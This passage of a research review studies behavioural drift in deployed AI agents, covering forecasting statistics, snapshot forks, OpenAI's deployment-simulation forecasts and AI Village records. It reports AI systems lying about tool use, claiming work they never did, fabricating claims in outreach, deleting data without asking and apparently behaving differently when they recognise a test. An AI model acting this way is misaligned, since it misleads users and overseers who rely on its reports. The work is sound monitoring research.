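
Records without drift can also mislead. Suppose a laboratory predicts drift in 10% of deployments, and researchers obtain 12 independent records. If the prediction is correct, the chance that none of the records shows drift is 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 28%, so finding no drift would be only weak evidence against the prediction. Researchers would need 29 records without drift to bring that chance below 5%.

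This arithmetic works only for independent cases, and 15 agents in one shared chat are not 15 independent cases. They read the same messages, take up one another's habits and receive the same software update on the same day. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent cases is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 15 agents and an invented correlation of 0.5, the answer is 1.9. For many questions, such as whether a shared rule spreads, the whole village is a single case.

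The same caution applies in the laboratory. *E2SIM* (2026) follows ten simulated people for 56 days and calculates its margins of error by resampling those ten. The paper states that these margins leave out variation between runs of the whole simulation. Goyal and Ray put 160 questions to each of 48 invented histories but treat each history as one data point, which avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly.

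### Beating a prediction of no change

To judge a predicted rate, researchers need a measure of error and something to compare it with. Williams and colleagues use symmetric multiplicative error, which is

max(predicted / observed, observed / predicted)

A perfect prediction scores 1. A prediction of half or double the true rate scores 2, such as predicting 2% when the truth is 4%. The experiment's score is compared with that of a no-change baseline, which predicts that behaviour will stay at its last measured rate. The baseline requires no experiment, so an experiment that can't beat it adds nothing to a forecast of the rate.

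The next table applies both to four invented deployments.

| Deployment | Last measured rate | Experiment's prediction | Observed rate | Experiment's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 8% | 1.33 | 4.00 |
| B | 2% | 5% | 2% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 4% | 6% | 5% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| D | 3% | 6% | 3% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The experiment is closer than the baseline in A and C, the two deployments where behaviour changed, and it gets the direction right in both. Over all four deployments, however, its typical error (the geometric mean) is 1.68, against 1.50 for the baseline, because it also predicted drift in B and D, where there was none. It would be true to report that the experiment beat the baseline whenever behaviour changed, but that would be little help to a developer, who doesn't know in advance which deployments will change.

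The measure breaks down when either rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues replace the rate K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which turns 0 in 1,000 into about 0.05%. The measure also depends on which outcome researchers count. If an agent follows a rule 98% of the time and the prediction was 90%, the error is 1.09. If researchers count violations instead, the same prediction is 10%, the true rate is 2%, and the error is 5. Researchers should therefore decide what to count before they see the result.

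### Copying an agent to find the cause

A record can show that behaviour changed without showing why. Suppose the bicycle-shop agent starts giving too many free deliveries in May. Its notes had been building up since March, the owner moved it to a newer model in April, and someone edited its prompt on 1 May. A dated list of changes, like the one the AI Village keeps, narrows down the possible causes but can't separate those that overlap.

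Researchers can separate the effects of the notes, the model and the prompt with a snapshot fork, in which they copy the agent's saved memory at a given date and run the copies under different conditions. In the shop, one copy would keep everything as it was in May, and three others would each restore one thing: the March notes, the old model or the old prompt. All four would answer the same 100 complaints. If only the copy with the March notes stops giving free deliveries, the later notes are needed to sustain the habit. To study a human intervention, such as the owner deleting some notes, researchers would fork the agent just before the deletion and carry it out in only one copy.

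*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. An agent began with a self-description that stressed careful reasoning, and a second model scored how strongly its answers showed a decisive, action-first style. The score was 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after Tallam rewrote the description to favour quick decisions. The agent then built up memories of users who rewarded speed, and the score stayed at 7.0. When Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place, the score fell only to 5.4. This means 68% of the shift remained, calculated as (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0).

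The memories made no difference to that score while the new description was in place, so an operator who checked only then would have thought them harmless. The 68% comes from five test tasks and one family of models and can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, but the design shows how a fork can expose an effect that would not appear in an ordinary log.

Model upgrades need similar treatment. Goyal and Ray had two small models write notes on the same histories, then had each answer questions from both sets of notes. When each model used the other's notes instead of its own, one model's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and the other's fell by about 13. The swap made almost no difference when the models stored facts in a fixed format. A sudden change on the day of an upgrade may therefore come from how the new model reads old notes, even if no habit had been building up in those notes.

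Researchers also need to separate the effect of a memory's content from the effect of having any memory at all. Dabas and colleagues therefore counted as drift only the damage that biased memories caused beyond that caused by neutral ones.

*ContextEcho* applies forking to real work, using 57 coding sessions that programmers donated. At set checkpoints, the experimenters copy the session, ask the copy a question such as which programming language it likes best, and discard the copy so that the question cannot influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they ask the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. The change in manner was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. An experiment that predicted a slow build-up would have been right about the direction of the change but not its timing.

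The forks also showed that text from an unrelated session shifted the model's manner about as much as the session's own history did, so the cause was exposure to real agent work in general, not the events of one session. The size of the effect is less certain, because the five judge models disagreed on whether the average shift was positive or negative.

A fork may be impossible because the old model has been retired or the operator never saved the agent's earlier memory. Even when a fork is possible, it copies the agent without its customers, so it can show how the May agent would answer a given complaint with the March notes, but not what would have happened by July.

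## A completed test: forecasting chatbot misbehaviour from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have tested a laboratory method against a real deployment. They forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, without looking at how it was behaving, and later counted how often it did. The forecasts concern a change of model, not drift, but this is the closest existing case to the test that drift experiments need.

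### One new reply to each old conversation

The method, called deployment simulation, works like a snapshot fork repeated over hundreds of thousands of conversations. It has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next reply.
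3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix a set of instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a grader (another language model) follows them to label every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. If it flags 40 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast for hate is 40 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

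The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These versions reason in writing before they answer. The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, programming tools and anything with an attached file, so the rates describe ordinary chats by people who let OpenAI use their data. Of the 20 categories, 11 cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as claiming to have finished work the model never did. All 20 are rare, and the most common, stating as fact something the model treated as untrue in its reasoning, occurred in about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies.

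### Forecasts fixed before anyone looked

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were outcome-blinded. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues ran hindcasts.

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, shortly before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The model had been in use for weeks by then. In the registered plan, they predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler methods, and that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 replies per 100,000.

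One of the simpler methods was the no-change baseline, which here reused the previous model's rate. The other was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used for release decisions. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the forbidden-content categories.

### Better at direction than at rates

Williams and colleagues predicted whether each rate would rise or fall by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Across the three releases, 13 rates in the nine shared categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

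Comparing two simulations helps because they share many errors. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, the simulated harassment rate fell from 34 to 29 per 100,000, while the real rate fell from 70 to 56. Both simulated rates were about half the real ones, but the direction of the change was correct.

Of the 13 cases behind the 92%, nine come from the earlier releases and only four from the blinded forecast, although the simulation got all four right. Three of the baseline's six misses were ties. Challenging Prompts recorded no extremist replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change in extremism, and each tie counted as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the baseline 7 out of 10.

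The forecast rates are harder to judge. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, in either direction. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are consistently a hundred times as common as others across releases, and any method that knows which ones are common will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the prediction. The typical errors (geometric means) are also close, at about 1.75 for the forecasts and 1.80 for the old rates.

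The near-tie hides large differences between categories. The table gives six of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.18 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 | 2.18 |
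| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.03 | 2.55 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.20 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do a sum while presenting the step as a search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. But the simulation did predict the threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast based on the old rate could not.

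### Why the main hypothesis failed

For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p by

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

where N is the number of real replies in the sample and K is the number that misbehaved. A lower score is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the categories and asked how often an average at least as favourable would turn up if the sign of each difference were random.

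If the simulation were no better than the no-change baseline, a result at least this strong would occur about two times in three (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the claim that the simulation is better overall. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Under this score, an error of a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much as an error of a factor of 3.5 on extremism. Leaving out fabricated facts would give the simulation the better average, while leaving out lying about tools instead would put it much further behind, so the result is better read as undecided than as a clear loss for the simulation.

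A copying mistake shows how fragile the comparison was. The registered plan listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting the figure raised p from 0.20 to 0.66. The team also corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline. The simulation still beat that baseline (p = 0.047), but the researchers made the correction after seeing the results and don't treat the win as confirmed.

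Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour for the audit to find in the whole period. A simulation run afterwards showed that the method would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

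### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the laboratory doesn't behave like the real service, or because people's conversations change after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its rate when it continues GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its rate when it continues its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

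r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket holds the model and the laboratory constant, so it measures the effect of different conversations. The second holds the model and the source of the conversations constant, so it measures the difference between laboratory and service. The forecast will look perfect if these two effects cancel, for example if the laboratory halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it.

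For GPT-5.4, the laboratory caused most of the large errors. With a perfect laboratory, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, gives the laboratory's median error in a later version as 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the gaps for forbidden content but not all of those for misaligned behaviour.

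### Simulating the tools that agents use

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the files and services behind those tools have changed by the time of the test. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast.

So they had a second language model simulate the response to each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some live services.

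A judge model then saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same weaknesses. In later tests, a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending 42% to 43% of the time.

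A simulation that looks real to a judge can still give the wrong misbehaviour rates, and there is less evidence on whether the rates are right. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that serious overreach, such as deleting cloud data without asking, would happen more often than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff use. But some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was partly a forecast of a deployment that had already begun.

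### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, mainly by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test and by searching the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

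| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.84% to 76% |

Obvious features gave the conventional tests away, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

Newer models more often show signs of recognising a replay as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. The originals came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how readily each model's reasoning mentions such awareness.

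Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, 34 against 73. It still had about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Astra could still have behaved better because of suspicions it didn't write down.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts' average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

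Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some graders rely on it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out six categories linked to work with tools, including lying about tools, and found forecasting errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such a collection is almost useless for studying drift, which requires following the same user or task over weeks.

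The researchers also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models also ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. But both are laboratory methods that could be picking up the same general quality in a model, and neither ranking was checked against the other companies' real traffic.

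### Applying replay to drift

For the bicycle shop, a deployment simulation would take 1,000 emails from June, each with the correspondence and notes that preceded it, and have a new model answer each email once. This would predict the new model's behaviour in its first days, including any bad habit it picked up from the old notes. It would not predict what notes the new model would have written by September. In Zhu and colleagues' memory equation, the memory M<sub>t</sub> stays fixed and the updating procedure U never runs, so drift cannot build up.

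Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This is some evidence that simulating a single reply is enough for these 20 categories in ordinary chats. But they measured GPT-5.4 only in its second and third weeks of use, which is too early to detect changes that take months.

The real rate of emotional reliance, the category for replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the assistant, was three times the forecast. This may be because a model can build up such dependence over many turns, so generating one new reply in an old model's conversation would miss much of it. The test setup could also have failed to reproduce real deployment conditions. None of the 20 categories measures sycophancy itself, and OpenAI had no dedicated release test for it in April 2025 either.

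The finding most relevant to drift comes from the real conversations, where Williams and colleagues compared how much each category's rate varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed between models. The week-to-week variation was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories whose rates changed most.

It would be easy to read this as proof that deployed models drift, but several other causes could produce it:

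- OpenAI changed the system prompt and made other adjustments while the models were in service.
- The users and their requests changed, for instance with school terms or the news.
- Weekly counts are small. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or some 14,000 a week if they were spread evenly. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would then turn up once or twice a week, and by chance alone one week might have none and the next three.

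The finding still matters for testing drift experiments, because one week's rate is a poor basis for a no-change baseline, and a difference between March and June is weak evidence of drift without data from the weeks in between.

Replay could help separate these causes. Researchers could take conversations from the first and tenth weeks of a deployment and have one frozen model, with one fixed prompt, answer both sets. If the model's misbehaviour rates on the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, something in the conversations, including any saved notes, has changed. Researchers could then replace the tenth week's notes with the first week's and run the replay again. If the frozen model misbehaves at the same rate on both sets even though the rate in the deployment rose, the cause is more likely the prompt, the model or the software.

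Drift researchers could also use the check in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own deployment. Before using a compressed experiment to predict next year's agent, they could run it on an agent that has already worked for six months, starting from its first week's notes, and see whether the result matches the agent's actual record. Since the model would be the same, a mismatch would point to a problem with the experiment.

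Such a comparison requires the method to stay the same throughout the deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026, gave forecasts for that model and called the method experimental. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly score those forecasts. Scoring a six-month drift forecast would require a working copy of the original software and graders, including the grading language model, at the end of the six months.

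## Records from villages and networks of agents

Replaying old conversations shows how a model answers the next message, but not how it will behave after months of rereading its own notes. Two public records cover periods that long. The AI Village's record follows a few dozen agents from April 2025 onward, in enough detail for readers to see individual notes change. The record from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, covers far more agents in much less detail.

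### What the Village recorded

AI Digest, the charity behind the Village, released the *AI Village dataset* to researchers in 2026. It holds about 1.14 million computer-use turns (each an action, its result and usually a screenshot), 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 memory entries that agents wrote while consolidating their notes. The memory entries matter most for work on drift because a researcher can find the day an agent first wrote something down and follow it through later rewrites.

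The record is also much longer than any compressed experiment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025 and had taken 358,414 computer actions by November 2026, according to AI Digest's running profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. At one consolidation every 40 actions, that is about 9,000 consolidations, while the longest timelines in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark have 200 sessions.

Binksmith explains that when an agent has to shorten its notes, the organisers don't allow a very short rewrite, because it could wipe out most of what the agent knows. The notes carry over from one goal to the next. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, Kozobarich reports that rewriting tends to keep an agent's conclusions but drop its doubts. An agent may then read that it checked a document thoroughly and have no way to know that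 it only skimmed it.

One of Kozobarich's cases closely resembles the invented bicycle shop. In late 2025, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated it as a sign of interest and wrote in their notes that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The false claim grew from one email through a series of notes, and a compressed experiment with a tidy script might never have included such an email.

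Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* and the later accounts by Binksmith and Kozobarich show that the Village also grew a great deal.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 105 |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | 200 to 250 |
| Spring 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | More than 300 |
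| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | 1,080 |

A week in the last row contains 27 times as many agent-hours as a week in the first. If agents invented facts at a constant rate per hour, the weekly number of inventions would still have risen 27-fold. A single agent's week also grew from 10 working hours to 40, so no fixed conversion from laboratory sessions to calendar weeks can fit the whole record.

In 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning from 2025, Tekofsky's team found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Monthly counts of such cases, divided by agent-hours and made with one unchanged grader, could show drift, which a single total can't.

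### Why the change log comes first

The Village's code is not public, but AI Digest publishes a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system, models and roster. It asks researchers to read this log before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

In the Village, for example, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails late in 2025 to promote their projects, and most of these contained made-up claims. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, and in April 2026 they added a tool for requesting approval. A chart of unsolicited emails would show a steep fall, and a reader who didn't check the log for these two new rules could easily conclude that the agents had learned not to send such emails.

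Changes to the roster can mislead in the same way. The organisers removed OpenAI's o3 after it spent months spreading false information, including a list of 93 contacts that never existed. The Village's average accuracy probably rose that day, although no agent had changed.

AI Digest can only log the changes it knows about, which may not include those made by model companies. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe how the visible reasoning of both Gemini agents at one point turned breezy and began to include the phrase "easy peasy", while their chat messages and notes stayed as gloomy as before. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model had started to summarise the reasoning. If so, measuring the agents' mood from their visible reasoning would have shown a large shift caused by the summariser.

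Some dates also need checking. Binksmith writes that viewers could message the agents until August 2025, but Tekofsky writes that human chat ended midway through a sales contest that ran from 26 June to 16 July. The difference matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro's first crisis came during that contest. According to the dataset's guide, the Village's day count skips most weekends, but 22 June 2026 is day 447, which is correct only if weekends count. The messages' time stamps can settle both questions.

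### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

In the sales contest, each agent had to open an online shop. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking in the wrong places and recorded the failures as faults in the software. Tekofsky thinks these notes led it to expect the next misclick to be a software fault too. On 9 July 2025, Gemini published an appeal called "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". The next day, staff found that it was misusing the tool for locating buttons, and they restarted its computer.

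Gemini later wrote its own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the organisers added corrections. Gemini wrote that after the rescue it had only a day left to list its T-shirt, but the organisers point out that it uploaded the shirt with five days to spare. They also note that it had emailed their help desk before publishing the appeal and ignored the reply. Gemini's complaints were not all wrong, because its terminal did have a problem at one point.

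A second correction came on 9 December 2025, day 252, when Binksmith told the agents that most of the bugs they were reporting were their own mistakes. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini accepted this and wrote it into its notes as the "Day 252 Operational Reset". It now wrote that its long list of named software failures consisted of "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

By day 262, ten days after the correction, Gemini was again convinced that its computer was broken, as Pillay (2026) reported in *TIME*. During a chess tournament among the agents, Gemini asked staff to fix bugs that it said were ruining its games. When the staff suggested working around the problems, it withdrew from the tournament.

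By June 2026, Gemini had gone further and was blaming an enemy. In a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", it claimed to prove that an intelligent adversary was working against it through the system. On 22 June, the staff asked all the other agents to help and gave them remote access to Gemini's computer.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini might be mistaken. Gemini wanted to take down its firewall, and several agents urged it not to. They also proposed two simple tests, fetching a web page and doing a trial run of a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its claim about the adversary and wrote that the tests had disproved it.

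AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that this breakthrough took nine minutes. The AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) places the staff's message at 16:00 and the agents' main objections at 17:04, and gives about three hours for the full turnaround, including the work that followed. The two accounts may measure from different starting points. In both, Gemini abandoned a claim in one afternoon after repeating it for weeks.

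Gemini's notes contained the correction that evening and still did a week later. It resumed work on its assigned goals but was no more successful than before. It now attributed its failures to bugs instead of an adversary, though misclicks still caused most of them.

According to the November 2026 profile, also an AI-written summary, the retraction "didn't hold for long". The profile doesn't specify when Gemini relapsed, or whether the adversary came back or only the complaints about bugs. Gemini mentions no adversary at the start of its notes that month. It blames its own overconfidence for four failed code submissions, but traces its habit of working from the command line to a "critical GUI failure". Gemini also reported that month that a website's search and filters were completely broken, then admitted its tests were flawed.

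The false claims built up, fell away after a correction and built up again, at least twice. None of the laboratory curves looks like this. The compressed experiments could hardly have shown such a pattern, because they mostly let drift run without anyone correcting the agent.

### Where the drift was stored

The speed of the June reversal suggests that the story about an adversary was in Gemini's notes and recent messages. Nobody retrained the model that afternoon, so its weights presumably stayed the same, but the text it was reading changed.

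But the tendency to blame the computer returned after each correction, even when the notes recorded it in full. This suggests a cause outside the notes, most likely the model itself. Gemini 3 Pro, a different model with its own notes, developed similar suspicions, but the two agents shared a chat for months and could have picked up the idea from each other, which weakens this evidence. Poor aim with the mouse would also keep causing new failures for an agent to explain, whatever its notes contained.

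A fast reversal doesn't rule out a trained habit either. Text in a prompt can suppress such a habit for a while, just as an instruction to be blunt can make a flattering model less flattering. Tekofsky raises the underlying problem: the Village has only one Gemini 2.5 Pro with one history, which leaves open whether a fresh copy would go the same way.

Researchers could answer this with a snapshot fork. They would start four copies of the agent from the notes of Friday 19 June 2026, the last working day before the correction. Each copy would get the same tasks on an identical, working computer, with no other agents in the chat. The researchers would count how often each copy blames the computer for its own mistake before checking.

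| Model | Notes | If the notes hold the habit | If the model holds the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | As saved | Often | Often |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passages about bugs and the adversary removed | Rarely | Often |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Empty | Rarely | Often |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | As saved | Often | Rarely |

If only the first copy often blames the computer, the habit depends on both the notes and the model. The tasks should include a few real faults, so that an agent that never reports a problem isn't judged healthy. Each copy needs perhaps 20 runs, because the same model with the same notes can behave differently from one run to the next. Researchers should also count claims about an adversary separately from complaints about bugs, since Gemini's history suggests that the notes would cause the former and the model the latter.

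A second fork, from the morning of 22 June, could show what changed Gemini's mind. One copy would see the two successful tests without discussion. Another would hear 15 agents disagree with it but see no tests, and a third would get neither. If disagreement alone changes a copy's mind, Gemini may have given in to the majority, and another majority could persuade it to accept the old story again.

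The first crisis would make a good hindcast. Gemini published its appeal after the contest had been running for ten working days. At two to three hours a day and its average pace of 176 actions an hour, that is about 90 to 130 consolidations, few enough for a compressed experiment. Researchers could start ten copies from the notes of 25 June 2025 and count how many ask to be rescued. Nine would indicate that something about the model and its tools made the crisis likely, whereas one would indicate that the original run was unlucky. The model joined the Village before these events, so it could not have learned about them in training.

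For now, only AI Digest could run these forks properly. The dataset leaves out the exact prompts, though vetted researchers may get them later. It includes screenshots of the agents' computers but no copies of their disks. The disks matter because Gemini's manifesto, or another agent's bug report, could restore the story after someone has cleaned the notes. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that even short-lived agents with no memory can keep shared patterns going by copying what earlier agents left behind.

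### The same fundraiser, a year later

In spring 2025 the Village's agents raised $1,984 for charity. In April 2026 the organisers set a similar goal and planned for about the same number of hours, and the agents raised $510 from 17 donors. This looks like a repeated measurement, which drift research badly needs.

It can't measure drift, though, because drift is a change within one agent, and different agents did the work in the two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money in 2025. The main fundraisers in 2026 were newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with their own notes.

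Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop in donations mainly to a loss of public interest. In 2025, the main donors were people who followed the fundraiser and chatted with the agents. By 2026, the chat was closed to humans and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also spent much of their effort promoting the campaign to other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate.

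AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* also records some changes made during the goal itself. For weeks the agents believed they had to beat $232, until Binksmith told them the real figure. The tool for approving outreach was introduced about the same time, and a bug in it lost the first day's requests. Two more models joined near the end.

One episode in the 2026 fundraiser reveals more about drift than the totals do. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on some social media threads were only talking to themselves in circles, and it listed the threads to avoid. When it shortened its notes, the list became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky's team found the original entry and could compare the two versions. The change happened in one rewrite, so researchers could repeat that step a hundred times from the same saved notes and count how often the practical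 reminder becomes a warning about a threat.

The organisers could in principle run a better repeat of the fundraiser. Tekofsky mentions that retired agents can return with their notes intact. If the developer still offers a 2025 agent's model, the organisers could give that agent the same goal twice, once with its notes from that spring and once with its latest notes. The agents' conduct, such as the share of messages with invented claims, would be a better measure than the money raised, which depends on who happens to be watching.

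### A match found afterwards

In August 2026 the Village's organisers argued that their record had foreshadowed an incident at OpenAI, in which many agents in a research cluster coordinated in ways nobody had planned. They found parallels in the Village for most features of the incident, such as agents appointing themselves leader, leaving notes for one another or dividing up the work.

The organisers concede that this is hindsight and that they picked the observations that fit. With more than a year of transcripts from dozens of agents, they could probably have found parallels for a very different incident too. The Village also gives its agents a group chat and usually asks them to work together, so coordination there is much less surprising than in a cluster where most agents were supposed to work alone. The organisers also report one clear difference, which is that their agents had not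 resorted to desperate measures when given impossible goals.

The comparison would carry more weight as a forecast. Before reading the next incident report, the organisers could list 20 behaviours seen in the Village, including some they expect to be absent from the report, and give a probability that each will appear. Even a good score would show only that the Village reveals what groups of agents tend to do. To learn about drift, the organisers would have to forecast how the agents' behaviour changes over time.

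### Moltbook and the closed society

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts, comment and vote. Soon after it opened, people shared screenshots of agents founding a religion called Crustafarianism and calling for the end of humanity. To explain such behavior, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, stay cut off from humans and remain safe all at once.

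Part of their argument is mathematical. Let Θ<sub>t</sub> stand for the state of all the agents after round t and π* for the human standard of safe output. If the agents learn only from one another, each new state depends on the previous state and on nothing else, and therefore

I(π*; Θ<sub>t+1</sub>) ≤ I(π*; Θ<sub>t</sub>)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, the agents can't gain knowledge of human standards from a conversation that contains no new information about them. The formula allows that knowledge to stay constant, however, so it doesn't prove that safety must decline. For that, Wang and colleagues rely on a further argument about sampling. Each round trains the agents on a limited sample of their own output. A rare but important behaviour, such as refusing an unusual request, may not appear in the sample, and then nothing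 in the training preserves it.

They also experimented with agents based on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one version, the agents retrained on questions and answers they had generated, and in the other, they talked and stored summaries. Over 20 rounds of retraining, the average harmfulness of replies to adversarial requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and scores on a test of truthfulness fell. With stored summaries, harmfulness rose more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

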